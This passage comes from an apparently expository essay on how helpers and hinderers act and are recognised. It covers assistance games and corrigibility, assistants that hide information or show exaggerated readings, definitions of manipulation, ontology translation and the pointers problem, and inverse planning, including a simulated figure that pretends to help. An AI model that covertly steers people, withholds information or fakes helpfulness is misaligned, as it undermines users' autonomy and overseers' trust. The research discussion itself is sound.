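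Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users whose mistaken beliefs they had chosen. One user moved around a 7 by 7 grid with scrambled controls, so that "left" might mean "down". The method learned the scrambling more easily when it was the same across the grid than when it varied from place to place. Another user steered an object as if it had no inertia, and kept overshooting the target. The method recovered this belief and helped the user move straight to the target. In a further test, a standard program for inferring goals was wrong when it assumed that the user understood the controls, but accurate when it had the user's internal model.

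The 12 human players then each played 45 games of Lunar Lander with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. Their unassisted play best suited a slower game with weaker forces. With assistance, they landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). They also switched between actions more quickly, making 84 a minute instead of 18. The machine assisted each player using a model fitted to earlier players' games. A model fitted afterwards to the player's own games came out the same, so the players seem to have shared much the same mistake.

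On a scale from 1 to 7, the players' agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, even though the machine was replacing their commands. Their agreement with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" also rose, from 4.58 to 6.00. But the machine had made the game behave more as they already expected without teaching them the real physics, so players who believed they now understood it might be surprised if someone switched the assistance off.

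### Assistance games

This method copies one intended step at a time, so the machine doesn't need to know the person's goal, but a machine that plans further ahead does. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) writes this function as R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ), where *a*_H is the person's action, *a*_R is the robot's, and θ is the person's goal. The robot assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

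The standard assistance game assumes that both players know the robot's starting probabilities and agree about what each action leads to. This is the reverse of a multi-view decision process, where the agents know the goal but disagree about the facts. An assistance game cannot represent the traveller's disagreement with the man unless it comes entirely from their having seen different things.

Even with these shared beliefs, a robot whose only goal is to serve the person's interests can be impossible to correct. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player has one left to place. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top.

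A standard robot interprets the person's move as if she were building alone. Suppose she puts her block at the side. If she wants the first shape, this is her only correct move. If she wants the second, it is one of two equally good moves, so the robot gives it a probability of a half. If the robot's starting probability for the first shape was *b*, it becomes

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*)

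When *b* is below 1/3, this is less than a half. The robot puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts the last one at the side, which also makes the wrong shape. She has no move that prevents this. To an onlooker who knew what she wanted, the robot would seem to be thwarting her.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this with a robot that expects her to consider its reaction when she chooses her move. If she wanted the second shape, she would do slightly better to put her block on top, because a standard robot would then be certain of what she wanted. So if she puts the block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the first shape, however unlikely it thought that was. She can therefore correct the robot with a single move, which makes it *corrigible*.

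They prove that one round of such reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy whenever each goal has its own signalling move and the person loses nothing by signalling. Many tasks don't meet these conditions, and a move that suits several goals would only narrow down which goal the person has. Other researchers have worried that such a robot depends too heavily on people signalling as it expects. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it still gives people more control over the outcome than a standard robot does.

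### When good help hides things

A person often can't see everything her assistant sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that shares her goals would ever hide things from her. They define interference as choosing an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward.

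An assistant never needs to interfere with what a person observes if it knows nothing that she doesn't. In one example, the assistant installs software for her, and the installation has a 50% chance of working. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without an error report she should not run it, since she would lose 0.5 on average. With error reporting on, she can choose to run it only if the software works, for an expected gain of 0.5, so the best assistant turns reporting on and lets her see when the installation has failed.

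The result changes when the assistant knows something it can't tell her. Suppose she is choosing from a list of software versions, only some of which work with her other programs. The assistant knows which ones work but can only remove entries from the list, so its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions. Similarly, a man who didn't speak the traveller's language could help by taking down the signpost to the bridge, but to someone watching from a distance this would look like vandalism.

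If she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because she can infer that every version left on it will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if an assistant can send her unlimited messages without any drawback, it always has a best strategy in which it hides nothing. But they expect hiding to matter in practice, because messages take time to read, and people and machines can misunderstand each other.

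An assistant may also hide things from a person to learn what she wants. If she is choosing between two similar computers, it could make one look like a different type, and her choice would reveal which type she prefers. It doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preference.

A helper may also withhold details because the recipient makes mistakes. In another example, she must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells her which setting is right, and the full manual also tells her how much it is worth. If her chance of choosing correctly rises with the difference in value, and she is as error-prone as in the paper's example, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she chooses correctly more often when the right setting is worth 7,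 but she gains less from this than she loses from choosing wrongly more often when it is worth 1.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products, where the person knew half of what made each product good and the assistant could hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one, in effect choosing for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many wasted what she knew. An assistant with no information of its own made things worse by hiding products.

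An assistant can give someone true beliefs by showing them false readings. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) suspected that Lunar Lander players underestimate how far the craft is tilting. Their program estimated each player's error and exaggerated the tilt shown on screen to cancel it out. The 12 players kept the craft significantly more level with this assistance. They had all played without it first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, though the researchers point out that the improvement was sharp when the assistance began. The program aims to make the player's beliefs match its own, so it helps only if its own are more accurate.

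### Steering and manipulation

An inspector who compared that indicator with the craft's real angle would find that the program shows players false readings. Studying the toll would also reveal that the man is exploiting the traveller's beliefs to change her route. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Research Spotlight* on multi-view decision processes notes that, in technical terms, a machine that steers a person is carrying out an adversarial attack on them. The machine can penalize some actions, as the toll does, or change how much influence the person's actions seem to have.

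*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation draw on an incentive to change someone's behaviour, an intention to do so, covertness and harm. The man at the roadside has an incentive, since he wants her to get home, and he sets the toll intentionally. If he doesn't say what the toll is for, he is being covert. Whether he has harmed her depends on the bridge. The paper allows that some paternalistic nudges might be "beneficial manipulations", but adds that even these may be harmful if they override a person's autonomy.

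Other definitions differ on whether he is manipulating her. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) defines manipulation by whose interests it serves, and accepts influence that serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. By this definition, the man is not manipulating her, though a hidden purpose would still make his toll objectionable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, which would include a toll whose purpose he conceals. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. The exaggerated tilt indicator would not be deception in this sense if it gives the player a true belief about the craft, but it might be if the player also comes to believe that the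 indicator is accurate.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that current frameworks can't yet reliably tell an AI agent's beneficial support from manipulation. Secrecy is some evidence of a bad motive, because a hinderer usually has more to lose from an honest explanation. But a helper may have a reason to keep quiet too. For example, in the theorem by Dimitrakakis and colleagues, the guaranteed gain is larger when the recipient underestimates the helper's influence.

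The size of the toll doesn't reveal the man's motive either. The toll must exceed 3 to send her to the ferry, and that threshold depends only on her own beliefs and utilities. He would set the toll just above 3 whether he wanted to save her from a fallen bridge or knew the bridge was sound and wanted to slow her down.

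## What if the two agents do not share the same concepts?

The man at the roadside can work out what a diversion is worth to the traveller because his model contains everything her utilities refer to: a bridge, a ferry and a home. The calculation combines his probabilities with her utilities, so both have to refer to the same states. If they don't, a helper can't do the calculation, however accurate its probabilities are.

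### Balancing the humours

For centuries, European doctors believed that health depends on a balance between four fluids, or humours: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Suppose a woman who believes this has a brother with pneumonia. She thinks his fever comes from too much blood, and she asks a modern doctor to balance his humours. The doctor's model includes bacteria, oxygen levels and white blood cells, but no variable for the balance of the humours, and no laboratory can test for it.

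Even if the doctor aims de dicto at whatever she wants, he still has to find something in his own model to aim at. He has several candidates for what "balanced" means, and the table shows, with invented figures, how likely each treatment is to leave the brother balanced in each sense.

| What "balanced" could mean | Antibiotics | Fever drug alone | Bloodletting |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is healthy in a month | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
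| He looks and feels cool tomorrow | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| He has less blood than before | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| His sister believes he is balanced | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Suppose balance is worth 10 to her and imbalance 0. Antibiotics are then worth 2.5 more to her than bloodletting if "balanced" means healthy in a month, and 10 less if it means having less blood. The doctor could also conclude that there are no humours to balance, so every treatment is worth 0 to her.

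Most doctors would try to make the brother healthy, but they can't get that goal from medical knowledge alone. They are guessing that the woman wants his humours balanced only because she wants him well. If so, she is mistaken about how to make people well, and the doctor can help her much as he would help anyone with a false belief about how actions work. But if she valued the balance for its own sake, as some people value ritual purity, he couldn't avoid the problem this way.

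### The pointers problem

John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that nearly everything people value has this feature. We infer trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches our eyes. A variable that an agent infers instead of observing is a *latent variable*. In Wentworth's account, human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models. They depend on the true values of those variables, not on our estimates of them, so we want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us.

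Sometimes we never find out whether we got what we wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would mind if they left our names off, though we might never know.

An AI that ignores this can badly misjudge what a person wants. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but the person notices only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may then conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. It could ask the person to rank its possible actions instead, but some actions won't fit into the person's model. For example, someone who lived before modern science would have had no concept of genetic engineering.

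The AI also can't simply adopt the person's model, because it would then make the person's mistakes. But if it keeps its own model, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined in it. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, such variables refer to, and what it means for them to refer to something.

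In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) separates the mismatch of ontologies from several problems that tend to come with it. People can't think through all the consequences of what they value, so an AI has to decide what a fuller evaluation would look like. Someone has to direct the AI towards human values without writing them all down. The same behaviour fits many combinations of values and beliefs. And an AI that is still unsure what people value may find it easier to change their values than to satisfy them. Even an AI that knew a person's values and beliefs exactly would still face the mismatch, because the values would be expressed in concepts it doesn't use.

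Demski's own example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden thing that causes low mood, poor sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce each other. Suppose some people can think of depression only as one thing and want to be rid of it, while an AI models all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. The AI understands their condition better than they do, but nothing in its model matches their goal. It could try to convince them that they are cured, but that is not what they asked for.

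In a review of Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy asks the question more formally, as how to translate a utility function from the user's model into the AI's different, superior model. Kosoy points out that this is very close to an older problem, in which a single agent changes its mind about what the world is made of.

### When one agent changes its own ontology

An agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new model in which its goal is no longer well defined. LessWrong's entry on *Ontological crisis* gives the example of someone who loses faith in God, and with it the view of life their goals depended on. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that is built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the machine learns quantum physics, its new model may not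 contain atoms as distinct objects.

De Blanc's proposal is to leave the old utility function alone and build a mapping, φ, from new states to old ones. Because a new state may not match any one old state, φ gives probabilities. The utility of a new state *s* is then an average over the old states *t* that it might correspond to:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*t* | *s*) × U_old(*t*)

The method finds φ by searching for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. It translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, translates the prediction back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction, and also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. The best pair of mappings minimizes the total difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

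De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and each position next to an end with its counterpart. It split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. So the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

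The agent's goal made this an easy case. If it had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same mapping would give that position a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. We cannot tell from the corridor whether standing in the middle really is half as good.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that both models have the same sensors and actions. This last assumption fails for the doctor and the sister, since he can order blood tests and she can't. The method also matches states by their role in prediction, without considering what the agent cares about. *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) describes a related approach from psychology, a program that matches concepts between two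 people or cultures by how each concept relates to others in the same system.

### Concepts that both agents would find

Translation would be easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts, and there is evidence that they often do. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning. They also cite evidence that artificial neural networks contain representations of human concepts. They ask when one agent can be sure that a concept in its own model is also present, in some form, in another agent's model.

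Suppose two agents observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each agent has a latent variable that explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. An agent's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out its value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that an agent can be certain that its variable is a function of the other agent's, whatever variable the other agent uses, if and only if its own is a natural latent.

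The other agent's variable must capture everything that X₁ and X₂ share. A natural latent can be read off either part, so it is among the things they share, and the other agent's variable must determine it. Conversely, the other agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its variable, so a concept is guaranteed to translate only if it can be read off each of them alone.

Temperature is a standard example. We can tell the temperature of a whole gas at equilibrium from any sizeable portion of it, and once we know the temperature, the details of one portion tell us almost nothing about those of a distant one. The theorem also holds approximately. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two results nearly always agree. The theorem guarantees that someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's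 bias can work out the first result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty remaining on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

Let X₁ be the sick brother's temperature and X₂ his cough. Suppose his sister and the doctor agree about how these are related, and that either one is enough to show that he has the illness. Her variable "too much blood" and the doctor's variable "infected lungs" might then carry the same information under two names, which would let the doctor translate much of what she says. But the theorem covers only observations that both agents predict alike, and she expects bleeding to cure the condition while the doctor doesn't. He therefore can't use the theorem to work out whether a patient who has been bled, but is still infected, counts as balanced in her terms.

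Natural latents don't always exist, and even a small difference in probabilities can leave two agents with different concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a cable that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, and the second agent's is empty.

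This may be reasonable, since one short experimental report can change how scientists divide up their subject. The essay offers a partial fix, which is to construct the latents so that the two agents roughly agree on what each value implies, but the guarantee weakens as the number of variables grows. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* considers a helper that isn't sure which model the recipient has. It shows that if a latent stays natural however the helper weights the candidate models, it is approximately natural in each of them.

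Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with whole systems of concepts instead of one concept at a time. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions by fetching every notebook labelled with any of those questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Putting differential equations in their own notebook helps, for example, because questions about fluids and about animal populations both need them. Eisenstat proved that any two people who organise the same information nearly as well as possible will have approximately equivalent notebooks. *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this.

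The two agents' concepts often don't match one to one. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) gives examples where each variable in one system corresponds to a small group of variables in the other, as we would expect with "depression" and its symptoms. The theory still lacks realistic examples, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) makes a similar criticism of natural latents. So these theorems explain how two agents can share a concept, but nobody has used them to translate a real person's goal.

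### Letting the recipient judge the translation

Demski doubts that translation is quite the right aim. Two ontologies may have no good translation between them, and a helper should then recognise this instead of simply using the best one available. The recipient's concern is whether the helper keeps track of what she cares about, by her own standards for what counts as keeping track.

She can believe that someone else does this better than she does. Demski imagines meeting a psychiatrist who also has a doctorate in psychology, a good knowledge of philosophy and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. We might trust this person's judgement of how depressed we are more than our own, even without understanding the theory. Similarly, seeing the doctor's patients recover could lead the sister to believe that he is better than she is at telling when someone's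 humours are balanced.

Demski suggests that an AI should pursue a person's values using models that she believes track what she cares about. She has to believe that the AI's estimates are correlated with the truth. Requiring them to be correlated with her own estimates wouldn't work, because the AI could achieve that by fooling her.

Kosoy's review proposes a formal version. A person's model changes as she learns, so we should think of her as starting with a *prior*, a set of hypotheses with a probability for each. Kosoy supposes that all the hypotheses refine one rough model, in which the person's utilities are defined. Each hypothesis comes with a map, ι, from its detailed states to the rough ones, so the utility of a detailed state *s* is r(ι(*s*)), where r is the utility of a rough state. If the sister's rough model contains only "well" and "ill", the theory of humours and the theory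 of germs can both refine it, and she can switch from one to the other without changing her goal. If the rough model contains humours, the theory of germs may not be a refinement of it.

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should take on the user's prior as well as her utilities, so that she has good reason, by her own beliefs, to use it. Kosoy argues that the AI could still do better than she does because it can observe and do different things, which includes having access to a computer. Similarly, the doctor can start from the patient's beliefs and add his evidence, such as records of how patients fared with and without bleeding. If those records would persuade her, he can act on them. This comes close to measuring the benefit by what an informed recipient would believe.

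It also carries a risk for the brother. If no evidence would change the sister's belief in bleeding, then by her standards a bloodletter tracks the balance of the humours better than the doctor does.

### Can anyone else choose the translation?

Some people object to any general method of translation because the recipient has preferences about how to carry a goal into a new ontology. Demski develops the ghost example to show why. A person bases their whole morality on keeping the ghosts of their ancestors happy, and explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in those terms. They then learn that there are no ghosts. They might drop the explanation and keep the rules, drop everything the ghosts had justified and live for pleasure and beauty, or try to work out which of the rules they would have come to value anyway.

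A helper that used de Blanc's method, or looked for natural latents, would in effect choose one of these for them. Predicting their reaction wouldn't be enough either, because they may not trust their first reaction and may want advice or time to think. Imposing a better model on someone also seems unnecessary. If the person trusts the AI's model, an AI that starts from the person's beliefs will end up using that model anyway. If the person doesn't trust it, they have reason to object to plans based on it.

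But a general method does not have to settle every case. It could find matches for "tree" and "fever", and report a failure for "ghost" instead of returning its best guess. The objection then applies only to the failures, where the helper would have to consult the recipient. Since most people's everyday concepts seem to match, those cases may be fairly rare, though they could include things people care about deeply.

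### Reading goals off the physical process

A more ambitious idea is to bypass the recipient's concepts and look at the process that produces her choices. Her brain is a physical system that carries out computations. If a helper could identify them, it could ask which goal they are well suited to achieving. Kosoy's review mentions a framework that might support this, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Its hypotheses are about the physical world and the computations that take place in it, and an agent's utility can depend on both.

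This could in principle work for an agent whose language the helper doesn't know. But Kosoy says it is unclear whether the framework can reasonably be applied to humans. Even if it can, the goal it finds in the sister's brain may be about humours. The helper could restate that goal directly only if the goal depended on something the helper's own model also contains, such as the computations in her brother's brain that make him feel well or ill.

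### Does "helpful" survive a change of ontology?

An AI that tries to be helpful needs a concept of helpfulness as well as a translation of the recipient's goal. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that this concept may not translate either. Helping people achieve their goals can't include manipulating them into having different ones, so a definition of helpfulness needs a way to tell manipulation from good advice.

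Byrnes thinks people draw this line using an intuition about free will. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the person presses it, we trace the act back to Bob's will and say he manipulated them. We treat a will as the start of the chain of causes. But people's decisions and desires all have earlier causes, including their biology and what others have told them. The better an AI can predict a person, the less sense it will make to the AI to ask whether a decision was really the person's own.

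Byrnes considers possible replacements and finds problems with each. One could compare what a person wants after talking to the AI with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing, but telling people plain facts also changes what they want. One could forbid the AI to care what people end up believing, but then it couldn't teach them anything difficult, because a good teacher notices confusion and plans how to clear it up. Another proposal defines an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means. But someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would still count as an agent if they made a clever plan to get them.

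Byrnes currently guesses that manipulation, empowerment, corrigibility and helpfulness have no definition that is both precise and useful for making AI safe. Byrnes isn't reassured that people manage without one, because people who become good at influencing others tend to use the skill freely and call it inspiration or leadership, and an AI could do the same.

In reply, Wentworth suggested that any general intelligence has to break problems into smaller ones, and that the parts working on them must not overwrite each other's goals. A capable AI would therefore need some notion of non-manipulation for internal use. Byrnes answered that a person drying a sweater for a night out doesn't need such a rule, because the wish to look nice stays in the back of their mind. Wentworth pointed out that people do lose sight of their original goal while working on a smaller one. Neither offered a definition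 of non-manipulation, so it is still a conjecture that a natural one exists.

Byrnes's argument applies to some kinds of help more than others. An agent can act on a belief about what would serve someone's goal even if it believes the person's will has causes. A doctor who could predict the sister's every thought could still be trying to cure her brother because the sister wants him cured. The difficulty arises when the helper's act would change the goal itself. We can often deal with this by judging the act against the goals the person had beforehand. If the sister wants her brother well, telling her about germs serves that goal, but persuading her to stop caring about him doesn't. This test gives no clear answer, though, when she is unsure what she wants and has asked for help working it out.

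### When the question has an answer

A well-meaning helper can also mistranslate the other agent's concepts. If the doctor sincerely takes "balanced" to mean "not feverish", and would change his mind if the sister corrected him, he is trying to help her even if he has misunderstood.

Whether his act would serve her goal is a separate question, which can have a definite answer without a single correct translation, as long as every translation she would accept gives the same answer. Suppose she would accept either "healthy in a month" or "cool tomorrow". Antibiotics are better than bloodletting in both senses, by 2.5 and by 2, so a doctor who chooses them over bloodletting is serving her goal as far as he can tell. But compared with the fever drug, antibiotics are 1.5 better in one sense and 3 worse in the other, so the answer is only approximate until she says more about what she meant. The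 same is true of a treatment that restores a depressed person's sleep and appetite but not their mood.

If she would accept no translation of her goal into the helper's concepts, the question of whether the helper is trying to help her with that goal has no answer. A helper that is sure there are no ghosts can't be trying to make them happy, since it doesn't believe anything would. It can perform the rites to give a grieving person some peace, or help that person think about what to do now, but then it is helping with a different goal.

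A good translation can also exist without the helper using it. For the machine whose model contains only particles, an observer with enough computing power might be able to define "the traveller is home" as some enormous function of the particles' positions. But if nothing in the machine computes that function, or anything close to it, the machine isn't trying to get her home even if it happens to hold up the bridge while she crosses, and it isn't trying to hinder her if it knocks the bridge down.

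## Can behaviour alone reveal the motive?

An observer can see the man send the traveller to the ferry, but can't see what he believes about the bridge. If *p* is the probability he assigns to the bridge standing, he expects the diversion to be worth 6 − 10*p* to her. So if diverting her takes him no effort, a helper does it when *p* is below 0.6, and a hinderer does it when *p* is above 0.6.

The diversion therefore rules out a helper who trusts the bridge and a hinderer who doubts it. The agent could still be a helper who doubts the bridge or a hinderer who trusts it, and the observer most needs to tell these two apart.

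### What one diversion tells an observer

Suppose the observer starts with even odds on helper and hinderer, and is 80 per cent sure that the man thinks the bridge is down, whatever his motive. A helper would then divert the traveller with probability 0.8, and a hinderer with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(helper | diversion) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

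Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the man is a helper. If she has no idea what he believes, a helper and a hinderer are equally likely to divert the woman, so the observer learns nothing about his motive and the probability that he is a helper stays at 0.5. In general, the final probability that he is a helper equals the observer's probability that he doubts the bridge.

But the diversion does link his motive to his belief. Learning that he doubted the bridge would now show that he is a helper, although it would have been no evidence about his motive before the diversion. Watching him do the same thing tomorrow would add no evidence, because both explanations predict another diversion if his belief hasn't changed.

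Whether the bridge is actually standing matters only as evidence of what the man believes. If it is standing and most people nearby know that, the observer might put the chance that the man doubts it at 20 per cent, and would then be 80 per cent sure that he is a hinderer. He could still be a helper with a false belief, but that is less likely.

The calculation also assumes that the man's belief doesn't depend on his motive, but it may, because a hinderer has a reason to find out which route is worse. Suppose the bridge is standing, and the observer thinks that a hinderer would have a 0.9 chance of knowing this, while a helper would still have a 0.8 chance of thinking it was down. The probability that the man is a helper is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47 per cent.

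### Inverse planning

Real agents make slips, and most acts belong to longer plans. *Inverse planning* extends the calculation to such cases. It infers beliefs and goals from behaviour by asking which of them would make that behaviour a sensible plan. It starts from a model of how an agent chooses, usually one in which better acts are more probable:

P(act | goal, beliefs) = exp(β × Q(act)) / Σ exp(β × Q(*a*))

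Q(act) is the total reward the agent expects if it does the act and then carries on as well as it can, so it depends on both the goal and the beliefs. The sum runs over every act *a* that the agent could choose. The number β measures how reliably it picks the best one. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at a high β it hardly ever slips. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(goal, beliefs | acts) ∝ P(acts | goal, beliefs) × P(goal, beliefs)

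The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every combination of goal and beliefs, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose the man gives the traveller's utility a weight of 1 if he is a helper and −1 if he is a hinderer, and β is 1. These are the chances that he diverts her:

| | He gives the bridge 0.1 | He gives the bridge 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
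| Helper | 0.993 | 0.047 |
| Hinderer | 0.007 | 0.953 |

If all four combinations were equally likely at the start, the diversion leaves a 52 per cent chance that he is a helper. The figure is slightly above half because a man who gives the bridge 0.1 thinks more is at stake for her (5 against 3), so he slips less often.

Machine-learning researchers use a closely related method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that economists arrived at much the same mathematics separately. It also counts the unknowns an observer would have to infer. In a world with |S| states and |A| actions, |S|(|A| − 1) independent choice probabilities describe the agent's behaviour completely. The agent's rewards, its beliefs about what actions lead to and its discount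 on the future contain 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknown numbers. With ten states and three actions, the observer would have to infer 321 unknowns from 20 known numbers. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because those 20 numbers already describe everything the agent does in that world.

An observer therefore has to make assumptions about some of the unknowns. Most studies assume that the agent's beliefs about the world are accurate.

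### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman and colleagues made this assumption when they studied how people judge two figures in a maze. The small figure wanted to reach either a flower or a tree, and about four in ten of its moves failed. The large figure's moves never failed, and it could push the small one around. It might want to reach the flower or the tree itself, or it might want to help or hinder the small figure. Half of the 24 scenarios also included a boulder that only the large figure could move.

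Each scenario lasted 16 frames. The 20 participants saw each one in full and in three versions that stopped earlier, for a total of 96 clips. After each clip, they judged which of the four goals the large figure had and rated their confidence.

In the model, a helper puts a positive weight on the small figure's reward, and a hinderer puts a negative weight on it. The model calculates how an agent with each goal would behave, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each goal given what the agent did. Any movement can count as help if it brings the small figure closer to what it wants, including pushing it towards the flower, clearing the boulder away or stepping aside.

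Ullman and colleagues compared the inverse-planning model with one that used only what was visible on the screen. They statistically fitted this second model to the participants' answers, using ten cues such as how far the large figure had just moved and how far each figure was from the flower and the tree. Overall, the two models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cue model. The cue model was better at identifying when the large figure wanted the flower or the tree. But it was much worse at identifying helping (0.67 against 0.86) and hindering (0.66 against 0.81), and worse still at telling the two apart (0.44 against 0.73).

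In one scenario, a large figure wanders over both a flower and a tree, so at first it could want either of them, or neither. In frame 8 it blocks a small figure's path, which participants and the inverse-planning model both treated as strong evidence of hindering. Eight frames later, the cue model still couldn't separate hindering from helping, because the distances between the figures show only that one is paying attention to the other, which both helpers and hinderers do. The cue model also transferred badly, with a correlation of only 0.42 on scenarios with a boulder after it was fitted to scenarios without one.

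These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements. The participants had an easier task than the observer at the roadside because they didn't have to consider whether the large figure was mistaken about the maze. If the large figure could have believed that the small one was heading for the tree, blocking the way to the flower could have been an attempt to help.

### A figure that pretends to help

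A hinderer may also choose its acts for the impression they make. Wu and colleagues built this into the animations in which a blue figure moves boxes while a red one tries to reach a star in time. Their blue figure has a *social goal*, χ, which is the weight it gives to red's reward, and it can also have a *presentational goal*, ρ, which is the weight it gives to looking helpful. Leaving out the cost of moving, its reward is roughly

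χ × (red's reward) + ρ × (red's estimate of χ)

A blue figure with a negative χ and a positive ρ wants red to fail but also wants red to think that blue is helping. Blue is rewarded for red's belief at every step, so it has a reason to keep up the pretence for as long as possible.

The first experiment left pretence out. Red planned its route to the star without thinking about blue, and blue simply helped or hindered. Inverse planning predicted what participants thought blue was trying to do, with a correlation of 0.93. To predict whether they thought blue had made a difference, the researchers removed blue from the scene and simulated red's journey many times with some random variation. The share of runs that ended differently predicted participants' answers even better (0.97). They then modelled judgements of responsibility as a weighted sum:

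responsibility = *a* + *b*₁ × intention + *b*₂ × difference made

Intention received a weight of 0.69, and the difference blue made received 0.25. This combination fitted 30 of the 50 participants better than any other model. Replacing intention with the effort blue had put in lowered the model's correlation with the responsibility ratings from 0.93 to 0.74. Pushing a box into red's path can take as much effort as pulling one out of it, so effort alone doesn't show whether blue wanted to help or hinder red.

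In the second experiment, red watched blue to infer its intentions, and could wait for blue to clear a path. Blue knew this and could exploit it. In one of the 24 animations, blue walks up to a box and picks it up, as if to move it out of red's way. Blue then leaves the box where it was, and red has to turn back and runs out of time. Red is fooled because it assumes that blue isn't acting to influence an observer.

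Participants usually saw through this, and some remarked on how crafty blue was. The model's inferences about blue's intentions again matched theirs closely (0.94). But participants were less certain than in the first experiment and more divided about what mattered. The weight on intention fell to 0.38 and the weight on the difference made rose to 0.55. The combined model still had the highest correlation overall, at 0.92, but it was the best fit for only 14 of the 50 participants. Most of the others seemed to rely mainly on either intention or the difference made.

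Participants had two advantages that an observer often lacks. First, they answered after the animation had ended, when blue had already left the box in the way. Until then, a pretender does much the same things as a helper, so anyone judging earlier would have been in red's position. Second, nothing suggested that blue was mistaken about where the box was or where red was going, so it had no innocent excuse, whereas a hinderer at the roadside can say that he thought the bridge was down.

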